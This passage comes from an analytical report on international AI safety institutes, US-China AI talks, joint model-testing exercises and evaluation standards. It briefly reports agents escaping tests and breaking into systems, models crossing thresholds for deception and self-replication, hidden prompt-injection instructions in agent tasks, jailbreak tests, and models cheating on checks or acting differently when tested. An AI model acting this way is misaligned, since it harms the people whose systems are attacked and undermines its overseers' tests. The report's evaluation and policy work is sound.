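For each danger, the laboratory set a "yellow line", beyond which a model needs stronger safeguards and controlled release, and a "red line", beyond which its development or release should stop. No model crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for manipulation, and some reasoning models crossed it for deception or self-replication. None crossed it for cyberattacks. For biological and chemical weapons, the laboratory couldn't rule out that most of the models had crossed it.

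These results show that Chinese researchers study many of the same dangers as the British institute. But they are weak evidence about the models of late 2026, since the British institute's cyber ranges went from unsolved to solved within months. The laboratory chose the lines itself and develops its own models, so it has a conflict of interest similar to that of South Korea's science ministry.

CAICT has published safety benchmarks but lacks the power to regulate. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, requires companies to assess and register many public chatbots, largely to control what they tell users. A Chinese chatbot can therefore pass a demanding official check that reveals very little about its ability to take over a company's network. The regulator also shapes policy through TC260, a technical standards committee that updates the country's AI Safety Governance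 Framework, according to Geopolitechs.

Public sources don't establish whether CnAISDA has its own testers or budget, whether Chinese developers show its members unreleased models, or whether a member's test has ever delayed a release. Chinese agencies may also run secret tests, as American ones do, so CnAISDA's loose structure doesn't show that the Chinese state has little ability to test AI. Most staff at Tsinghua and the other members do other work, so counting them all as safety institute staff would be wrong.

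### India's hub and spokes

India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute in January 2025. Its hub is in the IndiaAI Mission, the government's programme for computing power, data, skills and start-ups, and its spokes are universities and other research organisations. The hub invites proposals and funds projects, while the researchers stay with their own employers. This differs from France's federation, whose four members are all public bodies with established duties.

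The approach is cheap. In March 2024, India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission with a budget of 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.25 billion) over five years. Safe and trusted AI received 204.6 million rupees (about $2.5 million), or 0.2% of the total. Spread evenly, that is about half a million dollars a year, compared with nearly $7 million for South Korea's institute in 2026. The comparison somewhat understates India's effort because universities pay many of the researchers, and the government may have added money since 2024.

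India's government chose eight projects in 2024, before it announced the institute, and five more in October 2025. The first group includes work on removing the effect of particular training data from a model and on reducing bias in medical AI. Three of the later projects detect faked audio, images or video, and one of these involves a state forensic service. The fourth examines gender bias in AI that advises farmers, and the fifth builds a tool for attacking language models to find their weaknesses.

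Most of these projects deal with harms that Indians already face, and foreign tests may miss some of them. An American test of bias is likely to cover race but not caste. India's constitution lists 22 languages, and an AI adviser that works well in English might misunderstand a farmer who mixes Hindi with a regional language. Universities across the country are well placed to find such errors because they have speakers of these languages and can work with local hospitals and farmers.

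The same structure suits frontier testing much less, which requires a permanent team and a secure facility. A developer would also hesitate to share an unreleased model with a dozen campuses. India could give one spoke the staff and security for this work and leave the rest as they are.

In November 2025, the AI governance guidelines from India's IT ministry gave the country's AI safety institute a technical role alongside a new governance group and an expert committee. The guidelines did not recommend a separate AI law at that stage, so the institute remained an adviser and could not require developers to hand over a model.

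The AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 added commitments that fit India's priorities. Leading AI companies, including American and Indian ones, promised to strengthen their testing of AI across languages and cultural settings, and to share anonymous, aggregated data on how people use AI. The summit declaration also supported a "Trusted AI Commons", a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice. All of this is voluntary. The promise on languages will help India's institute only if companies publish results for each language, because a good score in Hindi can hide a poor one in Assamese when results are averaged.

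### The American-Chinese dialogue

The American and Chinese governments both endorsed the New Delhi declaration, but they deal with each other on AI risks mainly through trade negotiators. In May 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing to start an official dialogue on AI. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, wanted a "protocol" to help keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

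China's commerce ministry confirmed in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) that the first session took place in September as part of the eighth round of trade talks. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng chaired it. After Xi's visit to Washington later that month, both governments announced the dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence". The White House said the next exchange would occur "by November 2026", and China said "in November".

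Bessent gave more detail on 10 November, saying he expected the two sides to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This part of the agenda was the closest to a safety institute's work, but China's public summary didn't mention it.

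Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and China's account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he referred first to "any military decisions" and then to "major" operations, a much narrower promise. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that the agreement appeared in no written statement, so there was no text to show which he meant.

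The leaders' meeting was not a session of the dialogue. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the next session would be on the 27th, evidently of November. By early December, neither government appeared to have confirmed that the session had taken place.

### What an incident channel can do

If an American company's agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, the hospital would see an attack from American addresses, and Beijing might suspect an intelligence agency. A prompt call could explain that the attack was an accident, identify the addresses and confirm that the company had stopped the test. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July could just as easily have attacked a Chinese organization.

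However, a government can only report incidents it knows about. In the Australian Medicare case, the American government could not have passed on any information until OpenAI had discovered the breach and reported it. The channel therefore needs a domestic rule requiring companies to report such incidents quickly.

The governments also haven't said who would staff the channel, what counts as a serious incident or what should happen after an alert. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) cites Christopher LaRoche, who wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria one side could still mistake a technical failure for an attack. A threshold based on effects would probably work better than one based on how powerful a model is. For example, each side could report any case in which an agent gained unauthorised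 access to a system in the other country.

Beijing would also have to believe the call, since a spy agency might describe a real operation as an accident. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need a habit of talking before a crisis. Regular reports of minor incidents would let each side check whether the other's accounts were accurate.

### Scientific contacts

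Researchers have worked together more easily than governments have. CnAISDA met foreign counterparts at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in summer 2025. Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance co-led the World Internet Conference's November 2026 report with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, who also chairs the European AI Office's scientific panel. Contributors included CAICT, Alibaba, Huawei, the British Standards Institution and the French GPAI Policy Lab, but none of the Network's institutes.

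The World Internet Conference report calls on countries to coordinate model tests so that others can compare and review the results, and to check whether developers keep their safety commitments. It found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it examined had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The report excludes military AI and doesn't represent any government's position, which probably made it easier to write but also means that nobody has to act on it.

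### Should China take part in technical work?

The most practical reason to include China is that people everywhere can download its open models. The American centre tested GLM-5.2 without Z.ai's permission, but it had to wait until the model was released. If a later model could help someone make a biological weapon, only a test before release would be of much use, and only the developer or the Chinese authorities could arrange one.

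China has a similar interest in American models, as the break-ins of summer 2026 showed. Neither country can protect itself from the other's accidents by testing only its own models.

There are also good reasons for caution. A developer that obtained another government's private test questions could train its next model on them, making the model appear safer or more capable than it was. Elicitation techniques could help a competitor improve its products, or help an army use those products. Working jailbreaks would be valuable to any intelligence service. Because some CnAISDA members are close to the state, American officials would have to assume that anything they told one member could reach others.

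Mistrust was growing as the dialogue began. The White House had accused Chinese entities of stealing American technology on an "industrial scale". Bessent said hackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models and that an American lead was the best defence. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Department of Commerce further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips rented in other countries. China threatened countermeasures, according to *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* in The Straits Times. Because the AI dialogue is part of the trade talks, a dispute over chips or minerals could interrupt it. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested in May that the two sides discuss chip exports in separate meetings.

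The security objections are strong against sharing test questions and attack methods, but much weaker against discussing testing in general. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, suggested starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. Gilad Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, proposed that the dialogue next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. The table shows how the two governments could apply these ideas.

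| Topic | What they could share | What they would keep private |
|---|---|---|
| Incident alerts | Contacts, reporting threshold, affected addresses, time the test stopped | Logs that contain working attacks |
| Containing agents | Rules on internet access and monitoring, descriptions of near misses | Layout of particular test systems |
| Reporting results | Number of runs, computing budget, margin of error | Unpublished tasks and answers |
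| Duties before release | Which checks each country expects from developers | Findings about unreleased models |

Much of the material in the second and third rows is already public, since the British institute has published the lessons of its July incident and the Network has published its advice on evaluation. Sharing it would therefore give away little, but neither side would learn from it how dangerous the other's newest models are.

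It would be more useful for both sides to test the same open model with the same public questions. Neither would need secret access, and if their scores differed, they could look for the cause in their settings, prompts or marking. The trade negotiators who run the dialogue can't do this themselves, so they would have to bring in people from the American centre and CnAISDA's members.

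## The joint tests and whether institutes get the same results

Members of the Network have already tested the same models together, as the United States and China could do. They published three joint testing exercises between November 2024 and July 2025. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no later joint exercise as of October 2026. South Korea reported a test of AI agents in June 2026, but it involved only its own institute and Singapore's.

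The models in these exercises are now old, so their scores don't indicate what current models can do. The exercises are still useful because they show how much a score depends on testers' choices.

### The pilot of November 2024

The United States, Britain and Singapore led the first joint exercise, finishing it just before the opening meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. The Network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* calls the exercise a "proof-of-concept" for testing across borders. Other members commented, but only the three leaders' work is on record.

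They tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. Slides by the Korea AI Safety Institute list three public benchmarks: GSM8K (school mathematics problems), SQuAD 2.0 (questions about short texts, some of which don't contain the answer) and MMMLU (multiple-choice questions on general knowledge in many languages). All three have fixed answers, which leaves little room for disagreement about marking.

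The American institute ran MMMLU in 14 languages, and the model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. According to the Korean slides, the pilot showed that testing in several languages was feasible and that the institutes needed to agree on their methods.

### Ten languages in February 2025

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, according to *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025), a summary that the network's members presented in Paris in February 2025. Vij, Chua and colleagues give the full account in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026).

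Singapore's institute tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The English set had 699 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts into the other languages, though some languages got only part of the set.

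Another AI model graded each answer as acceptable or unacceptable. People at the participating institutes also graded the answers, and their grades were used when they disagreed with the model's. On average, 85.1% of one tested model's answers were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The models did slightly worse in most other languages than in English. Protection against jailbreaks was weakest, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time. But on privacy, the models did worse in English than in other languages.

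The results came from a single run in each language. Singapore had first run the test three times in English and twice in Japanese, and considered the results consistent enough. Japan and Australia also repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests with the same settings but slightly different computing set-ups, which was the closest the exercise came to checking whether two institutes get the same result. The headline scores come only from Singapore's runs, so they compare languages and don't measure how closely the institutes agreed.

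Britain led a separate part on hacking. France contributed a benchmark of its own, and Japan and South Korea translated hacking tasks.

### AI agents in July 2025

Nine members, all except the United States, took part in the third exercise. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) names Singapore as the leader on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and Britain as the leader on hacking. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) adds Japan as a third leader.

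The tests of fraud and leaks had 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Hindi was new, and Cantonese and Malay were no longer included. Some tasks openly asked the agent to do harm. Others were harmless, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a hidden malicious instruction. In a third group, the agent could cause harm through carelessness, for example by posting a list of tweets without noticing that one contained a password. All the tools were simulated, so the agents moved no real money or data.

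Two models attempted each task once, and two other models and human annotators graded the attempts. The larger, closed model passed 33% to 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and averaged 46%. The smaller, open model passed 14% to 35% and averaged 23%.

For the hacking tests, Britain, Australia and the European AI Office ran two open models, called E and F, on 40 difficult tasks from a benchmark called Cybench and 79 easier ones from Intercode. They ran each task ten times, which makes 1,190 standard runs per model. With the standard instructions, Model E succeeded in 10.5% of Cybench runs and 67.5% of Intercode runs, and Model F in 8.2% and 56.5%. Each institute then changed different settings to see their effect. The exercise was therefore more useful for explaining why results might differ than for measuring how often institutes agree.

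### Why the same test can give different results

Even a perfectly translated prompt may not test the same thing when another country's institute judges the answers. One prompt in the second exercise was meant to test whether a model would help violate the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian institute judged the Cantonese answers by Canadian law, under which the copyright had expired in 2016, so the request was no longer harmful.

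Tests of agents are harder to translate because testers also have to translate parts of the software. If testers translate a name in the task but not in the tool, the tool may fail. The Hindi version replaced the Kenyan payment service M-Pesa with Airtel Money, which made the task more realistic for Indian users but slightly different from the original.

A poor grasp of a language can make a model look safer. In tests for leaks of sensitive information, the smaller agent's pass rate was 8 points higher in Farsi than in English. The Canadian institute thought the agent was less able to follow malicious instructions in Farsi, and expected models to become less safe in Farsi as they got better at the language.

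**Prompt wording.** The instructions for one Intercode task referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. Testers also tried adding two different versions of instructions on how to reason. Model E's success rate on Intercode fell from 67.5% to about 62% with either version, and Model F's fell from 56.5% to 55.6% with one and 50.8% with the other. A statistical analysis of all the hacking results found no significant effect from the wording, so chance may explain these differences. Two institutes that each ran only one version could easily have mistaken these differences for a real disagreement.

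A model chooses each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. When testers raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, the number of different actions Model E tried on Intercode rose by about 142%, while its average score fell by about 39%. Model F changed much less, probably because two other settings limited it to the more likely words. (The report's closing summary swaps the two models, but in the detailed analysis E is the sensitive one.) Two institutes could therefore both report a temperature of 1.0 and still have run different tests if their other settings differed. South Korea varied the temperature in the fraud and leak tests and found no significant effect on the larger agent, so testers can't assume that a setting matters equally for every model and task.

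When testers removed the tool for running Python, the models often ran it through the command line instead. Their success rates fell only slightly, but on Intercode, token use rose about 13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for Model F. An institute with a low token limit might have recorded many more failures.

Missing internet access had a clearer effect on one Intercode task. The models had to download a file that a tester could open in an ordinary browser, but the test environment prevented the download. Both models failed all ten attempts. Signs of problems with the test environment appeared in 13% of Model E's failures and 40% of Model F's. A more capable model might have found a way round these problems, so the failures weren't all unfair.

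Model E reached the limit of 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of its failed Cybench runs. Doubling the limit hardly helped, because the model mostly repeated approaches that had already failed. The British institute's later tests, with tens of millions of tokens, showed that more capable models can benefit from a higher limit.

The number of attempts also affects the results. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts but not others, as did Model E with 39 tasks. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt. An institute that reports the average success rate will get about 30%, while one that counts the task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds has a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of recording a success. Their results can seem to contradict each other even if both institutes describe them correctly.

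**AI graders and human graders.** In the second exercise, the AI grader disagreed with human graders on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, including 18.9% in Japanese and 15% in Telugu. In one prompt, the user asked whether they could run a DNA test on a named man's lock of hair. The model gave some warnings and then explained what the test would require. The AI grader accepted the answer because it was factual and included warnings, but a human grader rejected it because it seemed to encourage the test.

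Disagreement was higher with agents, at 15% to 41% depending on the language and the grader. It was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The AI graders were usually more lenient than people but were stricter in Mandarin, so institutes can't correct for the difference by subtracting a fixed number of points from every score.

Part of the increase in disagreement between human and AI grades may come from a better procedure. In the third exercise, organisers kept the AI grades off the human annotators' main sheet, after members complained that seeing them could influence people. The disagreement measured in the second exercise may therefore have been too low. Annotators also disagreed with each other. Some chose pass or fail for unclear cases that others marked "not applicable".

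If a task was malicious, an agent passed only by refusing outright. Some agents began a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question. Human graders counted this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, but some AI graders counted it as a pass because the agent had not finished the task.

An agent failed a harmless task if it refused or, in some tasks, if it couldn't use its tools properly. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. The overall pass rate therefore didn't distinguish dangerous agents from incompetent ones, and the French institute recommended a separate rate for each type of task. Members also had to decide whether some behaviour was harmful, such as sending personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

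Two institutes that publish different scores for the same model therefore can't tell from the scores alone whether the model behaved differently. They need each other's settings and grading rules, and usually the logs. The Network later turned some of these lessons into written guidance.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Even if two institutes agree on all of this, chance can still make their results differ. Suppose both test the same model and want to estimate the difference between their success rates to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates, *d* is the margin of error and *z* is 1.96, each institute needs this many runs:

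*n* = *z*² × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) ÷ *d*²

Uncertainty is greatest when success rates are near 50%. A margin of 10 points would then require *n* = 1.96² × (0.25 + 0.25) ÷ 0.1², or about 192 runs at each institute. With ten runs each, the margin would be about 44 points, and institutes with true success rates of 40% and 60% would get exactly the same score about 12% of the time. With 156 runs each, the number of tasks per language in the third exercise, the margin would be about 11 points.

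With 192 runs each, the institutes would have a margin of 10 points but would still miss a real difference of that size about half the time. Each would need about 392 runs for an 80% chance of detecting it.

The formula also assumes that the runs are independent, so that the result of one tells you nothing about the next. Real runs often aren't. Ten attempts at the same task share its difficulty and any mistake in its instructions, so they provide less information than one attempt at each of ten tasks. Statisticians can adjust for this by multiplying the required number of runs by:

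1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

*m* is the number of attempts per task, and *ρ* measures how similar results within a task are, from 0 (no more alike than results from different tasks) to 1 (always the same). If *m* is 10 and *ρ* is 0.5 (an invented value), the multiplier is 5.5. Each institute would then need about 1,056 runs instead of 192, and the 790 runs of a model on Intercode would give only as much information as about 144 independent runs.

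Adding tasks therefore usually helps more than adding attempts. In the hacking tests, uncertainty fell over the first five attempts at each task but changed little between five and ten. The British institute's statistical tool, HiBayES, groups attempts by task and tasks by benchmark instead of treating every run as independent.

If two institutes use the same tasks and want to know only whether they agree on those tasks, they can compare their results task by task. This removes much of the effect of difficulty, because a hard task is hard for both. But neither this nor extra runs can correct a mistake that affects all of one institute's runs. If an institute's test environment blocks a download that a task needs, every run of that task will score zero, and repeating it will make the wrong result look more certain.

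### Who took part, and whether the United States withdrew

An institute that only translates and grades can notice a strange answer, but it can't check whether its own set-up would have produced the same one, so it matters which members ran the models themselves. The table summarises every member's documented role in the three exercises, as recorded by Adan and colleagues.

| Member | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
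|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led, ran models | Led, ran models | Led, ran models |
| United Kingdom | Led, ran models | Led on hacking, ran models | Led on hacking, ran models |
| United States | Led, ran models | Comments on hacking analysis (weak evidence) | Did not take part |
| Japan | Not documented | Co-led, ran its own tests | Translated and graded |
| Australia | Not documented | Ran its own tests | Ran hacking tests |
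| European Union | Not documented | Comments and hacking analysis (weak evidence) | Ran hacking tests |
| France | Not documented | Supplied a benchmark, graded | Ran its own variation |
| South Korea | Not documented | Translated and graded | Ran its own variation |
| Canada | Not documented | Translated and graded | Translated, graded and analysed logs |
| Kenya | Not documented | Graded | Wrote tasks, translated and graded |

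More members ran models in the third exercise than in the second. Canada and Kenya have no recorded runs in any exercise, although they may have done work that the reports don't mention. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, but Singapore ran them and supplied the grading rules. Adan and colleagues argue that taking part in this way doesn't enable an institute to test models independently. They recommend that each participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise. This would also make the results more reliable, since more institutes could check them.

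The United States went from joint leader to absent within eight months. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) says that the country had withdrawn from joint testing commitments and that the Network's coordinating role was "increasingly nominal".

The participation records support part of this claim. The United States didn't join the third exercise, and even its small role in the second is uncertain, because it isn't listed as a contributor. The change coincided with Trump's return to office in January 2025, but the reason isn't in the records. "Withdrew from commitments" is too strong, since joint exercises were only a possibility in the Network's founding statement. Rost also notes that the United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris summit's statement in February 2025. But Britain helped lead the next exercise, so a country could decline to sign and still take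 part in joint tests.

The United States also stayed in the Network. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, American representatives attended the directors' meeting in July 2025, when the Network published the results of the exercise they had missed. Kenya, which had helped with that exercise, is not on the department's list of participants. A year later, the AI Security Institute still counted the United States among the Network's ten members.

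The third exercise used the American centre's version of Cybench, and the Network's 2026 guidance built on NIST's. These facts are better evidence of American influence than being on a list, which doesn't prove that a country contributes much. However, other members could use this public material without help from the US government.

The claim that the Network had come to exist mostly in name is weaker. Without the United States, the other nine members ran what they called their largest exercise so far, and the Network completed its first guidance document in July 2026. The best argument for the claim is that the Network apparently published no new joint testing exercise from August 2025 to October 2026, although its members agreed that evaluation methods had to keep up with AI. During that time, the best models went from failing the British institute's simulated attack on a company network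 to completing it.

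## Common guidance and standards for evaluation

The joint exercises showed that two institutes can easily get different results from the same model. Governments can reduce such differences by agreeing on what the terms mean, how to run a test, which results should cause concern, and when to accept another country's test instead of repeating it. By late 2026 the Network's members shared much of the vocabulary and a method for the simplest tests, but they had not agreed on thresholds for concern or on accepting each other's results.

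### Four levels of harmonisation

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the first best practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, defines 27 terms. Some terms still differ between organisations. The American centre writes "performance optimisation" where the Network writes "capability elicitation". The Network uses "evaluation" for a single set of tasks, while others call that a "benchmark" and use "evaluation" for the whole testing activity, so someone who reads that a model passed "the evaluation" may not know whether it passed one set of tasks or several.

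The document covers automated evaluations, in which software, often another AI model, grades the answers. It leaves out tests of agents and safeguards, studies of how much a model helps people, and assessments that need an expert's judgement. It therefore doesn't cover the British cyber ranges or Singapore's tests of finished products, though some of the advice applies to them. Members started with automated tests because new testers will probably run these first. After meeting in Seoul in July 2026, they planned to pay particular attention to agents next, according to the AI Security Institute.

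The Network has not agreed on how high a score must be to cause concern, and its guidance does not cover how to interpret results. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a paper from the Canadian institute published by Canada's industry ministry (ISED), mentions a post by the European AI Office's safety unit on which opportunities or risks an evaluation tests for. The post may help answer the open question about risk models, but it is one member's view. The American threshold for cyberattacks is secret, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory set its own yellow and red lines.

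The Network's published documents do not require members to accept each other's test results. Canada is developing a Trusted AI Certification, according to ISED's *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency*, but a national certificate has no force abroad unless another government accepts it.

### The Network's guidance, step by step

The guidance is for third-party evaluators (testers other than the developer) who use existing tests. For example, a tester comparing how well two models answer graduate-level science questions would first write down that purpose and define the ability precisely, including what the definition leaves out. If the questions also require advanced mathematics, a low score might reflect weak mathematics instead of weak science, so the tester should measure the two separately.

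The tester then looks for a suitable benchmark. The Network advises reading individual questions where possible and checking how difficult and varied they are, and whether models may have seen them in training. Automation can lead testers to choose benchmarks that measure what software can easily mark instead of what they care about.

To make results comparable, testers should mark every model's answers by the same criteria and with the same grader. The instructions and settings may differ if the aim is to measure each model's best performance, because a prompt that suits one model may work poorly for another. Two institutes with different aims could therefore both follow the guidance and publish different scores for the same model.

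The most specific advice concerns elicitation. A tester who keeps rewriting the instructions until the score rises may only be fitting them to the test questions. The Network therefore recommends dividing the questions into three separate groups: two to five questions for first experiments, 70–80% for adjusting the instructions and settings, and 20–30% for the final score. Testers should not look at the final group until they have finished adjusting.

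This protection makes the final score less precise. If a tester keeps 25% of a 500-question benchmark for the final score, that score is based on 125 questions. For a model that answers half of them correctly, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 125), or about 9 percentage points, compared with about 4 points for all 500. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says that a very large benchmark doesn't need such a large share for adjustments. Two institutes that wanted comparable scores would also have to divide the questions in the same way. The Network tells them to document the division but doesn't require a particular one.

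Testers should also record which company hosts the model. When several companies host the same open model, their versions can differ noticeably in ability, for example because some compress the model to save computing power. A tester whose scores differ a lot from the developer's should check whether this is the cause.

Testers keep complete logs of the model's work and the AI grader's, and record the exact versions of the model and the test software. They start with small trial runs to catch mistakes before the full test. They then check the transcripts, as the British institute does, for cheating by the model, such as looking up answers online or deleting a check that its program fails. The Network also warns that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, even if it never mentions this.

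Members have not agreed on which of these steps a tester with little money may skip. The French institute suggests first asking what decision the test will inform and which results would change that decision. Testers would then start with light tests and run more thorough ones only if they find something.

### NIST's draft and the February consensus

Much of the guidance builds on American work. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presented a voluntary draft, NIST AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. In July the Network still cited the draft. The draft and the Network's document recommend similar steps, but the draft also addresses developers and companies that use AI. Most of the draft's third part, on analysing and reporting results, has no counterpart in the Network's document. Smith (2026) reported in *NIST Seeks Public Input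 on Draft Best Practices* that the draft advises testers not to generalise a benchmark result beyond the test's purpose. The Network's document provides more detail on elicitation, where it draws on the British institute's protocol.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) identifies a gap in the draft's treatment of consistency, which the Network only partly filled. It reports that across 14 models and more than 500 benchmark runs, accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, but reliability improved only slightly. An average score doesn't distinguish between two agents that each succeed in 70% of attempts, even if one always fails at the same tasks, which its user can give to a person, while the other fails unpredictably. The Network also recommends repeated attempts, but mainly to reduce uncertainty, not to measure how consistent a model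 is.

The consensus points that the Network published on 13 February 2026 are broader than the July guidance but much less detailed. Members agreed that a report should describe each evaluation separately, that non-specialists should be able to understand the report's main findings, and that tests should consider different languages and cultures. The July guidance contains almost no advice on these points, although the second joint exercise had been mainly about languages. In February the AI Security Institute also reported that members could not agree on how flexible a template for test reports should be.

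The American government gave the consensus a political purpose that the British announcement does not mention. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that the American centre's participation aimed to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The technical points contain nothing specifically American, so other countries can use them without sharing this aim. But this language could make it harder to persuade Chinese laboratories to adopt the same methods.

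### What evaluators should share

The Canadian institute recommends openness by default. A report should explain the test's purpose and method, the version of the model tested, how uncertain the result is and any relationship between the testers and the developer. Testers should withhold dangerous data (such as detailed questions and answers about weapons), methods of getting round safeguards, and questions that could enter the training data of later models.

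How much detail readers receive depends on who they are. The public needs enough to understand the result, while governments and other institutes can receive sensitive material under suitable controls. A developer may need the full attack to fix the weakness. ISED suggests that testers who can't publish their questions about chemical weapons explain how they created and checked them, and possibly add some artificial examples. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) similarly argues that the British and American institutes should share some categories of information with the Network, withhold others and decide case by case on the rest.

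Even with these rules, security conflicts with reproducibility, because keeping a test secret makes it harder to repeat. Secrecy also makes a test's mistakes harder to find. The Princeton researchers showed that grading errors in τ-bench, a test of customer service agents, had distorted measurements of how well agents predict their own failures. After they removed the faulty tasks, nearly all the agents scored better. Outsiders couldn't correct a test this way if they weren't allowed to see it.

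But publishing a test can also make it less accurate, because models may be trained on its questions. Suppose a model can solve 60% of questions it has never seen, but 30% of a test's questions were in its training data and it gets all of those right. It will score 0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 60%, or 72%. If an institute had kept some equally difficult questions private, the model would score about 60% on those, and the institute would see a 12-point gap. With 500 published questions and 100 private ones, the margin of error on the gap would be about 10 points, so the gap would be barely detectable.

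The Canadian institute thinks testers must withhold a large proportion of the questions to reduce this problem substantially, because developers can use published questions to generate similar training examples. It doesn't specify an exact proportion.

A tester can also keep its questions secret and run the model on them itself. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST does this in the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, a programme it launched in July 2026, starting with models that interpret images as well as text. An institute could offer its partners the same service. They would get a score without seeing the questions, so they would have to trust that the questions were good.

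### From guidance to formal rules

ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations, publish standards that experts draft and national bodies vote on. Companies follow them voluntarily unless a law or contract requires them to. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages its AI, but contains no tests for frontier models.

NIST hopes to speed up work on testing standards with a "zero draft", a text that it develops with public comments and then offers to standards organisations as a starting point. It wants the draft to fit with current and future ISO/IEC standards on AI testing. NIST asked for comments on an outline by 12 September 2025, and asked reviewers to point out anything that was not ready for standardisation, which could be a lot because the field is so young.

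European standards can have more legal force. If a company follows a harmonised standard, meaning one written at the European Commission's request and listed in the EU's official journal, the law presumes that it complies with the duties the standard covers. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC write these standards. Their early work for the AI Act focused on high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring, rather than general-purpose models.

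The European Commission published the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but until a harmonised standard exists, the AI Act allows developers to rely on an approved code to show that they comply. Developers that don't rely on one have to show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

According to the Network, the Code's safety chapter requires model evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. This means that a result should not come from a fault in the test, should hold outside the test, and should be repeatable by others. The Code therefore gives these principles more legal weight than the Network's guidance has. But an engineer can't tell from the term "external validity" how many attempts to run, so the Commission may need guidance like the Network's to judge whether a developer's tests were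 good enough. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* offers practical advice on all three principles, partly for developers with duties under the AI Act.

| Document | Date | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | December 2023 | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires it |
| Harmonised standards for the AI Act | Commission's first request: May 2023 | Voluntary, but following one creates a presumption of compliance |
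| Code of Practice for general-purpose models | 10 July 2025 | Voluntary, but signatories can use it to show compliance with the AI Act |
| NIST zero draft on testing | Comments on the outline until 12 September 2025 | None; a proposal for standards organisations |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Draft of 30 January 2026 | Voluntary |
| The Network's consensus points | 13 February 2026 | None |
| The Network's guidance | July 2026 | None |

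National governments can also adopt the Network's guidance. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources published it on 24 July 2026 in *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models*. Publication alone doesn't make the guidance binding, but Australia's planned regulator could require companies to follow it.

On 13 October 2026, around 400 scientists from 34 countries called for an international body to set standards for containing AI capable of cyberattacks and to keep a registry of serious incidents. They considered the industry's voluntary commitments insufficient, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), which relayed Reuters.

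### One standard or several

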